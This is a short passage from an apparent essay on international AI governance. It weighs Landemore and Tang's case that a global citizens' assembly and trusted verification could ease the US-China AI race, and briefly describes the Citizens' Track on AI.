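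Landemore and Tang think this trust requires both verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the developers hire them and set the risk thresholds they use.

The argument is weakest in its assumption about what each country wants. If racing ahead while the other slows down were worth 12 instead of 6, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and more trust would not help. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well see the race this way. A global assembly would have no power over either government and would need inspectors to verify whether anyone had slowed down. It could also hardly recruit Chinese members freely without Beijing's consent. It might still give the two governments a proposal that neither had written, which both might find easier to accept.

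The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July 2026, after the Geneva meeting, it published recommendations for including citizens in the UN's 2027 Global Dialogue.
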